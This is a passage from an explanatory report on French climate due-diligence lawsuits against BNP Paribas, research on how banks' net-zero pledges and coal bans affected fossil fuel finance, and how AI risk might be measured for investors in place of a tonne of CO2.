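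The law covers harm resulting from the activities of a company, the companies it controls, and its regular subcontractors and suppliers. A borrower is a customer, so the claimants have to show that the harm a borrower does results from the bank's own activities. The same court accepted a similar argument about TotalEnergies' customers in June 2026, but TotalEnergies sells the oil that its customers burn, while a bank only provides money.

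### The oil and gas suit

Friends of the Earth France, Oxfam France and Notre Affaire à Tous served formal notice on BNP Paribas on 26 October 2022, according to Friends of the Earth France's *Towards a lawsuit against a funder of climate chaos* (2022). The bank replied in January 2023 that it would continue to support new oil and gas projects, and the groups sued on 23 February. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BNP Paribas lawsuit (re fossil fuel investment, filed in France)* describes this as the first climate suit against a commercial bank. It cites a report that BNP Paribas provided $55 billion for fossil fuels between 2016 and 2021, including $43 billion for eight European and American oil and gas giants, and was the largest funder of those eight companies.

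The groups criticise both the content of the bank's vigilance plan and the policies behind it. According to Climate Case Chart, they argue that the plan relies on other documents that contain no binding commitments, identifies climate risks too vaguely, leaves out Scope 3 emissions, and gives no full account of the bank's fossil fuel finance. They want the court to order BNP Paribas to:

- immediately stop financing, or investing in, companies that develop new fossil fuel projects;
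- use its votes and influence to make the companies it already invests in give up such projects, and sell its holdings if this fails;
- adopt and carry out measures compatible with a 1.5°C limit for everything else it finances that emits greenhouse gases.

BNP Paribas denies the allegations and maintains its plan complies with the law. It repeated this when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked companies about EU due diligence rules. In its *Vigilance plan* (2025), the bank reports that low-carbon energy, which includes nuclear power, made up 76% of its credit exposure to energy production in September 2024. It aims for 90% by 2030.

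That share could reach 90% even if the bank doesn't cut its fossil fuel lending. If the bank has €24 of fossil exposure for every €76 of low-carbon exposure, it could keep the €24 and raise its low-carbon exposure to €216. The share also covers only credit, so it probably leaves out bonds that the bank arranges for oil companies and sells to investors.

### The beef suit

The Brazilian organisation Comissão Pastoral da Terra and Notre Affaire à Tous sued BNP Paribas on 27 February 2023. Abadie and Hautereau-Boutonnet (2024) summarise the summons in *Global Perspectives on Corporate Climate Legal Tactics*. Marfrig has about 7.5% of the Brazilian cattle market and three large plants in the Amazon region. The claimants allege that farms supplying Marfrig have cleared forest illegally, seized land in protected indigenous territories and used forced labour.

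They calculate that BNP Paribas put €456 million into soy, beef and palm oil over ten years. Through an American subsidiary, it also joined other banks in selling Marfrig bonds. The banks together raised $3 billion, half in 2019 and half in 2021. Using a subsidiary does not take these deals outside the vigilance law, which covers the companies a group controls.

In 2017 BNP Paribas committed to removing deforestation from its portfolio by 2020. In its 2022 vigilance plan, it promised to serve beef and soy companies only if they had a strategy for zero deforestation by 2025 at the latest. The claimants object that this leaves unclear whether companies must end deforestation by 2025 or only have a strategy for ending it by then. They add that the 2017 commitment was to zero *net* deforestation, which a company can achieve while clearing old forest if it plants new trees elsewhere.

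The claimants also say that the plan mentions deforestation but not the invasion of indigenous land, conditions close to slavery, or methane from cattle. They ask the court to make the bank revise its plan and adopt better measures, including full tracing of cattle, checks on whether clients keep their promises, penalties for clients that don't, and a way for outsiders to report abuses. BNP Paribas answered their formal notice before the suit, but they found the reply inadequate. The bank's general position that it complies with the vigilance law applies here too.

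### Where the cases stand

The parties to both suits are still exchanging written arguments, according to Notre Affaire à Tous' *Rapport d'activité 2025* (June 2026). The parties in the beef case first tried mediation, but it failed and the case went back to the judge in 2025.

Climate Case Chart lists the oil and gas suit against BNP Paribas as pending, but its documents for the case include an appeal decision dated 18 June 2024. This is probably the decision in the TotalEnergies case, because the Paris Court of Appeal allowed the climate suit against TotalEnergies to proceed that day, and Notre Affaire à Tous mentions no appeal ruling in either BNP Paribas case.

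The delay is a problem because the bank updates its plan every year. The claimants served notice in October 2022, and BNP Paribas (2026) refers to a newer plan in its annual filing for 2025. In February 2023 a Paris judge dismissed claims about TotalEnergies' oil projects in Uganda and Tanzania, partly because the groups had served notice about one plan but by the hearing were making substantially different complaints about a later one. This objection now looks less likely to defeat the claim against BNP Paribas, since the court in the TotalEnergies climate case examined the company's 2024 plan even though the notice dated from 2019.

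### Is lending the bank's own activity?

Lending is a bank activity, and BNP Paribas accepts that the vigilance law applies to it. The harder question is whether a client's emissions or deforestation *result from* the lending. In the TotalEnergies case, the court interpreted "result" as a consequence or effect.

The claimants in the oil and gas suit ask the judge to interpret the law in light of the UN and OECD standards, which clearly cover banks. This is reasonable, because legislators had those standards in mind. But the standards also cover harm that is only directly linked to a bank, a category the French law lacks. It is easier to say that harm *results from* a loan if the bank contributed to the harm than if it was only directly linked to it.

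The claimants also rely on France's constitutional Charter of the Environment. In 2011 the Constitutional Council inferred from the Charter that everyone must be vigilant about environmental damage that might result from their activity. This duty is not limited to subsidiaries and suppliers, but the claimants would still have to show that the damage results from the bank's activity.

BNP Paribas's own plan gives the claimants some support. The bank maps the risks from its financing, investment and advice to corporate clients separately from its supplier risks. It describes this mapping as "within the scope of the duty of care", the plan's English name for the duty of vigilance, and considers climate change and greenhouse gas emissions in it. The court held similar references to climate risk against TotalEnergies. The bank could reply that it included its clients voluntarily, and that the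 plan attributes the risks to "the activities of BNP Paribas' corporate clients", not to its own.

BNP Paribas has a better argument from the structure of the law. A company that buys from a supplier also pays for the supplier's activities, yet Parliament wrote a separate rule for suppliers and limited it to established relationships. That rule would have been unnecessary if paying for an activity made its harm count as the payer's own. TotalEnergies could not use this argument in the same way, because it supplies the fuel that causes the emissions.

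The claimants could answer that paying suppliers is incidental to most companies' business, whereas providing money is a bank's business. The law has no exemption for banks. If it did not cover finance, BNP Paribas would have to be vigilant about its office supplies but not about a loan for an oil field. That would be odd, though Parliament may not have had banks in mind.

### A loan, a project and a bond

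The Paris court's two tests are a strong causal link and influence over the emissions. No court has yet applied them to finance, so their effect on different kinds of finance has to be inferred.

**A project loan** fits the court's reasoning best. Suppose a bank lends €1 billion to develop one oil field. The money builds the field, which produces oil, and almost all of the oil is burned. The bank also has influence, because it can set conditions or refuse the loan before construction starts, and it often pays out the money in stages. If it is one of ten lenders, it has less influence but can still refuse to take part.

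BNP Paribas could object that another bank might have made the same loan. The court did not accept the equivalent objection, that rival producers might have supplied the oil, as a reason to leave customers' emissions out of TotalEnergies' plan. A judge who followed that approach could require the bank to include the field's emissions in its risk map, and could leave the question of other lenders until assessing the bank's measures against those emissions.

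**A general corporate loan** is less directly connected to emissions. An oil company that borrows €1 billion for general purposes may use it to drill, build a wind farm, pay dividends or repay an older loan. The oil it extracts will burn, but the loan does not necessarily increase extraction. The link is stronger if the company does little besides develop new oil fields. The bank can negotiate conditions before it signs, but a large company with many lenders can more easily refuse them.

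This is a problem for the claimants because their main demand concerns companies that develop new projects, and therefore covers general loans to those companies. They chose this approach because, if the court restricted only project loans, an oil company could take out a general loan and spend it on the same field.

**A bond issue** is the hardest to fit within the court's reasoning. Investors, not the bank, provide the money, and the bank has most of its influence in the weeks before the sale, when it can decline the work or insist on conditions. The causal link is stronger if the bond funds a specified project, but with many bonds, as with general loans, the company can spend the money however it chooses.

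A court could still require a vigilance plan to cover all three, since the plan is meant to prevent harm and the bank has some influence at the start of each. According to *TotalEnergies court ruling raises questions over corporate climate plans* (de Briant, 2026), the June judgment raises questions about other large French companies' investment decisions as well as their climate plans. But it is a first-instance judgment under appeal, and judges would have to extend it considerably to cover a general loan or a bond.

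### Does a traceable harm make the case easier?

The beef suit looks more like the cases due diligence was designed for. Investigators can identify a cleared piece of land, the people who lived there and the farm that put cattle on it. They can then trace the cattle to the slaughterhouse, although this is harder if the animals pass through several farms first. Brazil already has a rural land register and transfer documents for animals.

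| | Oil and gas suit | Beef suit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Worldwide | On particular land, but with effects on the climate too |
| Identifiable victims | No | Yes, including indigenous communities and farm workers |
| Conduct behind the harm | Generally lawful | Allegedly illegal |
| Does the client's product necessarily cause the harm? | Almost always | No, because farmers can raise cattle without clearing forest |
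| Can the client stop the harm and stay in the same business? | Only to a limited extent | Yes, by changing suppliers or their practices |
| Is the client a supplier of the bank? | No | No |

Tracing the harm to Marfrig does not solve the statutory problem, because Marfrig is the bank's client and the farms supply Marfrig, not the bank. In a separate suit against the supermarket group Casino, the claimants complain about deforestation by farms that supplied beef to Casino's subsidiaries in Brazil and Colombia. The vigilance law expressly covers subsidiaries and can cover established suppliers, so these claimants, unlike those suing BNP Paribas, don't have to treat someone else's conduct as an effect of finance. Notre Affaire à Tous expected a hearing in the Casino case at the end of 2026.

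The two parts of the TotalEnergies reasoning also favour different suits. The causal link is stronger for oil than for beef, but a bank has more influence in the beef case because it can ask Marfrig to trace its cattle without asking it to stop selling meat. If a court required both parts to be very strong, the oil suit could fail on influence and the beef suit on causation.

The bonds give the bank less regular influence. The summons criticises BNP Paribas for not suspending contracts with companies involved in abuses, but a bank that has sold a bond to investors usually cannot cancel it or recover the money. Its next chance to influence the company may come when the company needs to issue a new bond to replace an old one. Of the Marfrig bonds, $1 billion was due in 2026, $500 million is due in 2029 and $1.5 billion is due in 2031.

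Part of the beef claim also concerns a diffuse harm, since the claimants rely on the carbon released by clearing forest and the methane from cattle. Better tracing could keep cattle from cleared land out of Marfrig's plants, but the remaining cattle would still produce methane.

### What could the court order?

Even if the court decides that the law covers finance, it may refuse to order the bank to stop financing oil companies that develop new fields. The court refused to ban TotalEnergies from developing new fields because the law leaves the choice of specific measures to the company, and a ban on financing is also a specific measure. The court may refuse to order a particular system for tracing cattle for the same reason.

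The claimants have a better chance of obtaining a fuller risk map and more convincing measures. BNP Paribas's 2025 plan compares sectors by their number of "salient" risks. Agriculture, food and tobacco have 14, materials and minerals 13, and energy other than electricity 11. The bank considers severity and likelihood when deciding which risks are salient, but each one counts equally in the totals. The law requires a company to rank its risks, and a court could reasonably ask whether this count gives enough weight to climate change.

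The oil and gas claimants also rely on the Civil Code's rules on ecological damage, on which the court postponed its decision in the TotalEnergies case. They further invoke what they call the bank's "unilateral commitment of will", meaning that it bound itself by publicly promising to act on climate change. In its plan, BNP Paribas says it is committed to aligning its activities with the Paris Agreement, and names the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario among the sources for its targets. That scenario needs no new oil and gas fields with long lead times, so the claimants can ask why the bank finances companies that develop them. The bank can reply that using a scenario to set targets is not a promise to follow it in every loan.

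### The suit against Bpifrance Assurance Export

On 1 December 2026 Notre Affaire à Tous announced a suit against Bpifrance Assurance Export, which guarantees French companies' export contracts on behalf of the state. The group's legal complaint, set out in *Bpifrance Assurance Export assignée en justice pour son soutien à des projets* (2026), is that the agency did not assess the climate and environmental impacts of what it supported. This claim is closer to the British and Norwegian cases about assessing oil projects before approval than to the demand that BNP Paribas stop financing certain companies.

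The effects of an export guarantee are also easier to trace than those of a general loan, because the guarantee supports a particular contract. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, the agency issued a guarantee for a rural electrification programme in Senegal. The agency works under state control and can set environmental conditions before it agrees to a guarantee, so it probably has more influence than a bank that arranges a bond.

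The agency will probably dispute that it made no assessment. For the most significant projects, Bpifrance Assurance Export (2026) publishes quarterly information on environmental and social consequences and any conditions it has set. It also reports the carbon footprint of its export-credit portfolio and commits to carbon neutrality by 2050 (*Empreinte carbone*, 2025). The footprint is a weaker defence than the project information, because a total for contracts already guaranteed does not show whether the agency examined a project's emissions before agreeing to support it.

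## Has climate due diligence changed what banks and investors finance?

No court has yet ordered a bank to cut its fossil fuel finance, so researchers have instead studied the effects of voluntary commitments, which many banks adopted under pressure from campaigns like the one against ING. General promises to reach net zero have had little or no measurable effect on lending. Specific bans on coal finance have made it harder for coal companies to borrow, and some power stations probably closed earlier as a result. Yet banks' total finance for fossil fuels was as high in 2025 as in 2021.

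### Net-zero pledges

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with United Nations support. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 in the sectors that emit most. More than 138 banks joined, and together they held over 40% of the world's banking assets. They had to report their progress, but it was unclear what would happen to a bank that missed its targets.

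*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024), also published as a European Central Bank working paper, is the most detailed test of these pledges. It uses the central bank's credit register, with data on nearly every business loan above €25,000 within the euro area from 2018 to 2023. The register covered 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined the alliance. The paper also uses regulatory data on euro-area banks' lending worldwide.

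A bank's oil lending can fall because oil companies want to borrow less, even if the bank's pledge had no effect. The researchers therefore checked whether members cut lending to their targeted sectors more than other banks did. In the strictest test, they compared members' and non-members' loans to the same company in the same year, so that a change in the company's need for money would affect both groups.

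They found that members' lending to the targeted sectors had fallen by 20% since 2018, but that it had fallen equally at banks that had made no pledge (The Japan Times, 2024). The estimates rule out, with 95% confidence, that joining the alliance reduced such lending by more than 2.7%. Members did not charge companies in these sectors noticeably higher interest, and they became slightly more likely than other banks to take on new clients there. They also did not increase their lending to renewable power projects any faster than other banks did.

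Many banks, including ING, say they prefer to persuade clients rather than leave them. Sastry and colleagues also tested whether this works, and found that companies that borrowed mainly from alliance members were no more likely than others to set an emissions target. Among 844 companies whose emissions the EU verifies for its carbon market, those whose main bank was a member did not cut emissions significantly more than the rest. Joining benefited the banks, whose environmental ratings rose by 0.77 points on a ten-point scale.

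The study leaves out the bonds that banks arrange, and it follows lending for only about two years after most members joined. Its worldwide data put coal, oil, gas and metal ores in one category, so a bank that moved from coal mines to copper mines would appear unchanged. If the alliance changed what all banks regarded as normal, the kind of "flywheel effect" Milieudefensie hopes for, members and non-members would have moved together and the comparison would not show it.

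Newer research on syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks make jointly, has similar findings. In *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that banks had on average shifted these loans away from high-emission sectors, but that banks with climate commitments had not done so more than other banks. They measured emissions by country and industry, so they could not tell whether banks had chosen cleaner companies within an industry.

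Two other studies did find changes in lending, though perhaps not in emissions. *Cross-border Green Lending* (Capera Romero and Artiga Gonzalez, 2025) found that banks made more green loans after joining the alliance, mostly in rich countries. Conventional loans to green sectors often fell substantially at the same time, so some of the increase may be conventional lending relabeled as green. *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2026) studied banks that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks climate targets. The economists Green and Vallee, summarizing an earlier version, report that these banks' commitments affected which companies could borrow, but that high-emitting companies did not reduce their emissions.

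### Bans on coal finance

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found a very different result for coal. They matched 126 policy statements on coal from 82 banks to about 7,000 loans and 13,000 bonds of 486 coal companies from 2005 to 2021.

Banks' coal policies varied a great deal, so researchers scored each one by the share of typical coal deals it would eventually ban. The Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out only new coal power plants and one destructive kind of mining, scored 0.14. The British bank Barclays scored 0.93. It banned finance for new coal mines and plants from 2019, then stopped financing companies that earned more than half their revenue from coal, a limit due to fall to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030.

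Each coal company's exposure to the bans depended on which banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the bans began:

exposure = sum over all banks of (bank's share of the company's past financing × strength of the bank's policy)

A company that had raised half its money through Barclays and half through MUFG would have an exposure of about 0.54 once both policies were fully in force. The researchers then compared companies of similar size in the same country and year. National coal policy or cheap natural gas would affect such companies similarly, so neither could easily explain a difference between them.

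Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed, roughly a typical difference within the sample, raised 20% less debt a year. Green and Vallee found no sign that these companies made up the shortfall by borrowing from new banks or issuing shares. After 2015, a coal plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41% more likely to close in any given year. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which makes it less likely that these companies' plants were already in worse shape.

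Green and Vallee estimated that banks' bans on financing coal had avoided about one gigaton of greenhouse gases by 2022. This is an upper limit, and they suggest halving it because other power stations had to replace some of the electricity. The abstract of the journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigaton. By the earlier estimate, current policies would deliver about 12% of the cut in coal-power emissions needed by 2050 to keep warming below 2°C. If every plant were as exposed to these policies as the average affected plant, the figure would be 43%.

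The finding that nobody replaced the lost money is less certain than the fall in borrowing. The data often don't show how much each bank contributed to a joint loan, so a company's remaining banks may have lent more without the data showing it. The data also omit most loans made by a single bank. But the companies' accounts show less long-term debt too, which would be surprising if loans missing from the data had replaced the lost money.

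### Why coal bans had an effect

Whether companies can replace lost credit depends heavily on how many banks withdraw. The banks that adopted coal policies had provided 60% of the coal industry's debt. Green and Vallee contrast this with Operation Choke Point, an American government campaign that pressed banks to drop businesses such as payday lenders. That campaign involved only a few banks, and an earlier study found that the affected companies replaced all the credit they lost. The calculation needed for ING's refinancing defence includes the share of withdrawn money that other lenders replace. This share was about 100% in Operation Choke Point and too small to detect in coal. A bank can't assume either figure for its own clients without knowing who else would lend to them.

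The effect of banks' coal policies also depends on the industry. Mines and coal plants are expensive to build and take decades to pay for themselves, so their owners need to borrow and depend on banks that know them well. The policies affected smaller companies and mining companies most, even though the rules for power generation were stricter. Electricity companies were probably affected less because they can still borrow to build something other than a coal plant.

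The bans were also specific enough to check. A bank that has promised to finance no new coal plants breaks its promise if it finances one, while a bank with a net-zero target for 2050 can defend almost any loan today. But specific promises don't always change lending. Green and Vallee cite research that found banks did not reduce their lending to the companies concerned after earlier promises to stop financing mountaintop coal mining. A ban on coal also costs most banks little, because coal is a small part of their business.

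These conditions hold only partly for oil and gas. A large oil company can pay for a new field out of its profits or sell bonds to investors around the world. Companies that export liquefied natural gas (LNG) look more like coal companies, because they build expensive terminals with borrowed money. Venture Global, an American LNG exporter, raised $32.9 billion in 2025, more than any other fossil fuel company, according to Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual report by a coalition of campaign groups. But only five of the 65 largest banks refuse to finance new LNG export terminals in general, so a company turned away by one of the five can ask many others.

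### Selling shares

Selling an oil company's existing shares takes no money from the company, so it can affect the company only through the share price. If enough investors refuse to own the shares, the price has to fall before others will hold more of them. The company then gets less for any new shares it issues, so its cost of capital rises.

The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). In their model, it depends on how much money avoids the targeted companies, how much of the market those companies make up, and how closely their share prices move with the rest of the market. They concluded that the effect was too small to change what companies build. They also detected no effect on the cost of capital of companies that entered or left a leading American index of socially responsible shares.

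One reason is that few investors take part. Berk and van Binsbergen put socially conscious money at less than 2% of American stock market wealth. Sastry and colleagues estimate that members of the banking alliance accounted for over 60% of bank lending in Europe, so the effect could have been much larger if those banks had withdrawn together.

A higher cost of capital might not reduce emissions anyway. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that companies with high emissions became dirtier when finance became more expensive, perhaps because they put off buying cleaner equipment. Companies with low emissions hardly changed when finance became cheaper, since they had few emissions to cut.

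This finding may be compatible with the coal study, because Hartzmark and Shue mainly measured emissions per dollar of revenue. A company short of money could keep its oldest equipment and become dirtier by that measure, while closing plants and emitting less in total. The effect also depends on what the company would do with the money. More expensive finance may delay a steelmaker's move to a cleaner furnace, whereas a coal plant has few ways to become clean, and the aim of restricting its finance is often to close it.

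### Using shareholder influence

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors keep their shares and use their votes. Green and Vallee cite some theoretical work that supports this approach, on the grounds that another buyer can replace an investor who sells, while a majority of votes can change what the company does.

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, provides the best-known evidence that investors can persuade companies to change. It uses the records of a large asset manager that made 2,152 attempts to change the environmental, social or governance practices of American companies between 1999 and 2009, and succeeded in 18% of them. Share prices rose after the successes and did not fall after the failures, so the requests did not seem to harm shareholders.

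A success meant that the company had done what the asset manager asked, whether or not its emissions had fallen. The asset manager also chose which companies to approach and probably preferred those that seemed willing to listen. Asking an oil company for a better report is much easier than asking it to produce less oil, because producing less could lower its profits and therefore the investor's returns.

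### How much banks still finance

Banking on Climate Chaos counts the loans that the world's 65 largest banks make to fossil fuel companies and the bonds and shares that the banks arrange for those companies. If only part of a company's business is in fossil fuels, it counts only that share of each deal. The figures below are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
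|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 largest banks | 906 | 804 | 727 | 843 | 906 |
| ING | 12.3 | 8.9 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| BNP Paribas | 20.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 10.0 |

Finance fell by a fifth between 2021 and 2023 but had returned to its earlier level by 2025. Of the 2025 total, $508 billion went to companies expanding their fossil fuel business, 27% more than the year before. TotalEnergies raised $16.9 billion, an increase of 86%.

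The totals measure new commitments, not money that banks are owed. A credit line counts in full even if the company never uses it, and a loan that replaces an old one counts as new, so years in which many companies refinance look worse. The data also leave out most loans made by only one bank, as well as lending by private credit funds, a growing alternative to banks. A fall in the total could therefore partly mean that these funds had taken over the lending.

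BNP Paribas halved its fossil fuel finance over the period, while ING's barely changed. Campaigners sued both banks, so being sued does not by itself explain BNP Paribas's cuts. Other European banks, such as Commerzbank and BPCE, also made large cuts in 2025. No study has separated the effect of the suits from that of energy prices, regulation and the banks' own plans.

### ING's promise on new oil and gas fields

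In September 2024 ING promised to stop all new general financing for "pure-play" oil and gas producers (companies that do little except find and extract oil and gas) that continue to develop new fields. When the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance assessed 400 financial institutions in 2026, ING was one of only two committed both to phasing out existing fossil fuel exposure and to stopping new finance, according to Argus Media's *Institutions lack fossil finance phaseout plans* (2026).

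In August 2026 the investigative news site Follow the Money reported that ING had since helped to finance three such producers, Aker BP and Vår Energi in Norway and NEO Energy in the UK. *ING funding oil firms it vowed to drop, report finds* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises the investigation. ING arranged more than $900 million in general loans and bonds for the three companies in 2025 and early 2026.

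ING declined to discuss particular clients. It said it had based its policy on the net-zero scenario of the International Energy Agency, and that the scenario gives no exact definition of a "new" field. Follow the Money answered that the agency treats any project begun after 2021 as new, and that each of the three companies had at least one such project. If ING can decide for itself which fields are new, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promise. A published list of excluded companies would have avoided the dispute.

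ING's own lending to oil and gas producers fell from €2 billion in 2024 to €1.4 billion in 2025. GreenTech Lead reports that the bank has cut this exposure by 71% since 2019. But those figures leave out the bonds that ING arranges, and they depend on which companies the bank counts as producers. *Digging deeper into ING's climate ambition*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns on corporate conduct, counted €26.4 billion of finance for companies expanding oil and gas production and infrastructure. ING had reported €2.5 billion for 2023. SOMO included companies that open new fields even if their main business is something else. Large diversified companies such as Shell fall outside ING's 2024 promise for the same reason, although they produce much of the world's oil and gas.

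### The end of the banking alliance

The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the end of 2024, as Republican politicians accused its members of boycotting fossil fuels and breaching competition law. Canadian banks, HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed, according to Trellis. The remaining members voted in October 2025 to close the alliance. The equivalent group for asset managers relaunched in February 2026 with weaker targets (Gratton, 2026).

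The alliance's end probably had little direct effect on lending. If joining did not change what banks financed, leaving should not change it much either. Fossil fuel finance had already risen by 16% in 2024, when most of the large American banks were members for nearly the whole year. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that founding members' share prices fell by about 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the pledge to cost the banks money. Later arrivals and departures had no significant effect on share prices, so investors seem to have cared little by then.

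The loss of specific bans is more worrying, given the evidence on coal. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs have replaced their coal exclusions with case-by-case reviews, and Santander has loosened its own. Banking on Climate Chaos found that 44 of the 65 largest banks still had a coal policy in 2026, two fewer than the year before, and that 34 had an oil and gas policy. The coalition thinks weaker policies contributed to the rise in finance but acknowledges that it has shown only a correlation. Bank of Montreal, for instance, dropped its ban on Arctic oil and gas but cut its fossil fuel finance by 20% in 2025.

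### The cuts to the EU directive

Voluntary pledges might have mattered less if European law had replaced them. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required large companies to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan, and to make their best efforts to align their business with the 1.5°C limit.

Banks had already won an exemption from due diligence on the clients they lend to, though they still had to carry it out on their own operations and suppliers. The transition plan was therefore the part of the directive that mattered most for lending, because a bank's plan would have had to cover the emissions it finances.

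In early 2026 the EU adopted amendments that removed the requirement for a transition plan, postponed compliance until 2029, and limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. The European Commission had proposed the changes to reduce the burden on business. It also wanted to delete a clause that required it to consider due diligence rules for financial services.

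The cases against ING and BNP Paribas rest on Dutch and French law, so the cuts don't decide them. The cuts do strengthen ING's argument that legislators have rejected a duty of this kind, but Milieudefensie can reply that repealing a duty to write a plan doesn't determine how much care a company owes to people it endangers.

### Pension savers who sue their own fund

Pension savers have tried a different legal route. A pension fund's trustees must look after its members' money, so a member can argue that the trustees have neglected the financial risks of climate change. Both the claimant and the person who owes the duty are then easy to identify.

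Mark McVeigh, an Australian who could not draw his pension until 2055, sued the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (REST) in 2018. In *McVeigh v. REST*, he argued that the fund had not told him how it was managing climate risk and had not taken proper care of his savings. The parties settled in November 2020, just before the trial, so no court ruled on what the law required of the trustees. REST acknowledged that climate change was a "material, direct and current financial risk" to the fund. It adopted a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and agreed to test its investments against climate scenarios and disclose what it owned.

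*McGaughey v. USS* shows how the choice of procedure can defeat such a claim. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, two members of Britain's main pension scheme for university staff, sued the directors of its trustee company. They alleged, among other things, that the directors had kept investing in fossil fuels without an adequate plan to stop. They sued on the company's behalf, which generally requires a wrong done to the company itself. The Court of Appeal refused permission in July 2023 because they had not shown that the directors' conduct had caused the company a loss. The court did not decide whether a pension fund must divest, and a claim directly against the trustee for mismanaging the scheme would raise different questions.

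Even a successful claim would protect the members' savings but not necessarily the climate. A fund that fears oil shares will lose value can sell them. If the trustees reasonably expect oil to remain profitable, a duty to protect savings may be a reason to keep the shares. A very large fund that owns part of almost every company has a stronger financial reason to want lower emissions, because it cannot avoid damage to the whole economy by selling shares. But its share of the benefit from any one company's cuts would still be small.

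## What could AI risk use in place of a tonne of CO2?

The climate cases differ in their legal basis, but they all rely on the tonne of CO2. Claimants used it to express ING's share of its clients' pollution, the cut they wanted from Shell and the gap in TotalEnergies' vigilance plan. Investors who finance advanced AI development have no equivalent unit. They could use computing power, test results, ratings or developers' own risk reports, but each is only a partial substitute. Risk reports address the risk most directly, but they rest largely on judgments that outsiders can't check.

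### What makes a tonne useful

A tonne of CO2 is the same whoever emits it, and accountants convert other greenhouse gases into CO2. A tonne of methane from fossil fuels counts as about 30 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years, but more than 80 over 20 years. Accountants therefore have to choose a period, but everyone who chooses the same one gets the same answer. Harm from AI has no common unit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, covers fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems, lost jobs and loss of human control over AI. People can use probability as the unit for a catastrophe, but only if they agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

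Tonnes can also be added together, so ten companies that each emit 10 Mt directly emit 100 Mt in total. Probabilities can't simply be added, since two developers that each had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe wouldn't have a 120% chance together. The sum is nearly right for small, independent risks, but the risks from different developers are probably not independent, because developers train their models by similar methods and could all miss the same flaw.

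A company can work out last year's emissions from the fuel it burned or sold. An AI catastrophe has not happened, and a year without one provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, and an investor thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a year without a catastrophe, the investor should still give the first expert a 49.8% chance of being right, and after ten such years 47.7%. Smaller incidents provide some evidence, but a developer that monitors its models closely will find more of them than one that doesn't.

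Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of CO2 ever emitted. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. If 2.5 million tonnes of emissions a year are attributed to a €1 billion loan to TotalEnergies, each year of the loan corresponds to about a millionth of a degree of warming. The relation covers only warming, and damage may rise faster than temperature. Nobody has even a rough equivalent for AI, such as a probability of catastrophe per unit of computing power.

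### Harms that accumulate and harms that don't

Some harms from AI accumulate much as emissions do. Criminals use many systems to write scam messages and make fake intimate images, and each new system or user can add to the total. A financier could in principle count a share of these harms as its own, for example part of the money people lose to scams written with one developer's model. The main obstacle is a shortage of data, which better statistics could largely fix. Bengio and colleagues found these harms well documented, but found limited systematic data on how common and severe they are.

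A catastrophe is different because one system could be enough to cause it. If a model helps one group build a biological weapon, millions of harmless uses by other people don't reduce the damage. In August 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against bioweapons requests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. That number resembles an emissions figure, but it doesn't measure the risk the gap created, which depends on whether any contractor was willing and able to misuse the model.

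The total risk therefore depends less on how much AI the world uses than on the most dangerous system and the weakest safeguards. A portfolio average could easily hide the one company that creates most of the risk.

### Three developers

An illustrative example shows what this means for an investor who wants to reduce the risk. Three developers each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. These are not estimates for real companies. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

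combined risk = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 2.97%

If one developer closes, the result depends on what the other two do.

| What happens | Combined risk | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All three continue at 1% | 2.97% | |
| One closes, the others stay at 1% | 1.99% | −0.98 |
| One closes, the others speed up and rise to 1.4% | 2.78% | −0.19 |
| One closes, the others rise to 1.6% | 3.17% | +0.20 |
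| One closes, the others slow down and fall to 0.8% | 1.59% | −1.38 |

In the third row, the other two developers replace about 81% of the risk removed by closing the first, which is close to the top of the 40–80% range in the American research on withheld oil and gas production. If the risk from each remaining developer rises above about 1.5%, closing the first increases the total risk. This could happen if the remaining developers hire its engineers and drop precautions to win its customers, or if the one that closed was the most careful. Closing a developer could also make the others safer, since they would have fewer rivals and less reason to hurry. There is no established estimate of which effect is larger.

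The assumption of independence also matters. If all three developers rely on the same flawed method, so that either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does, the combined risk is 1%, and closing one developer does not reduce it.

### A 5% investor's share

Suppose an investor holds 5% of one debt-free developer. The attribution formula for financed emissions would assign the investor 5% of the 1% risk, which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

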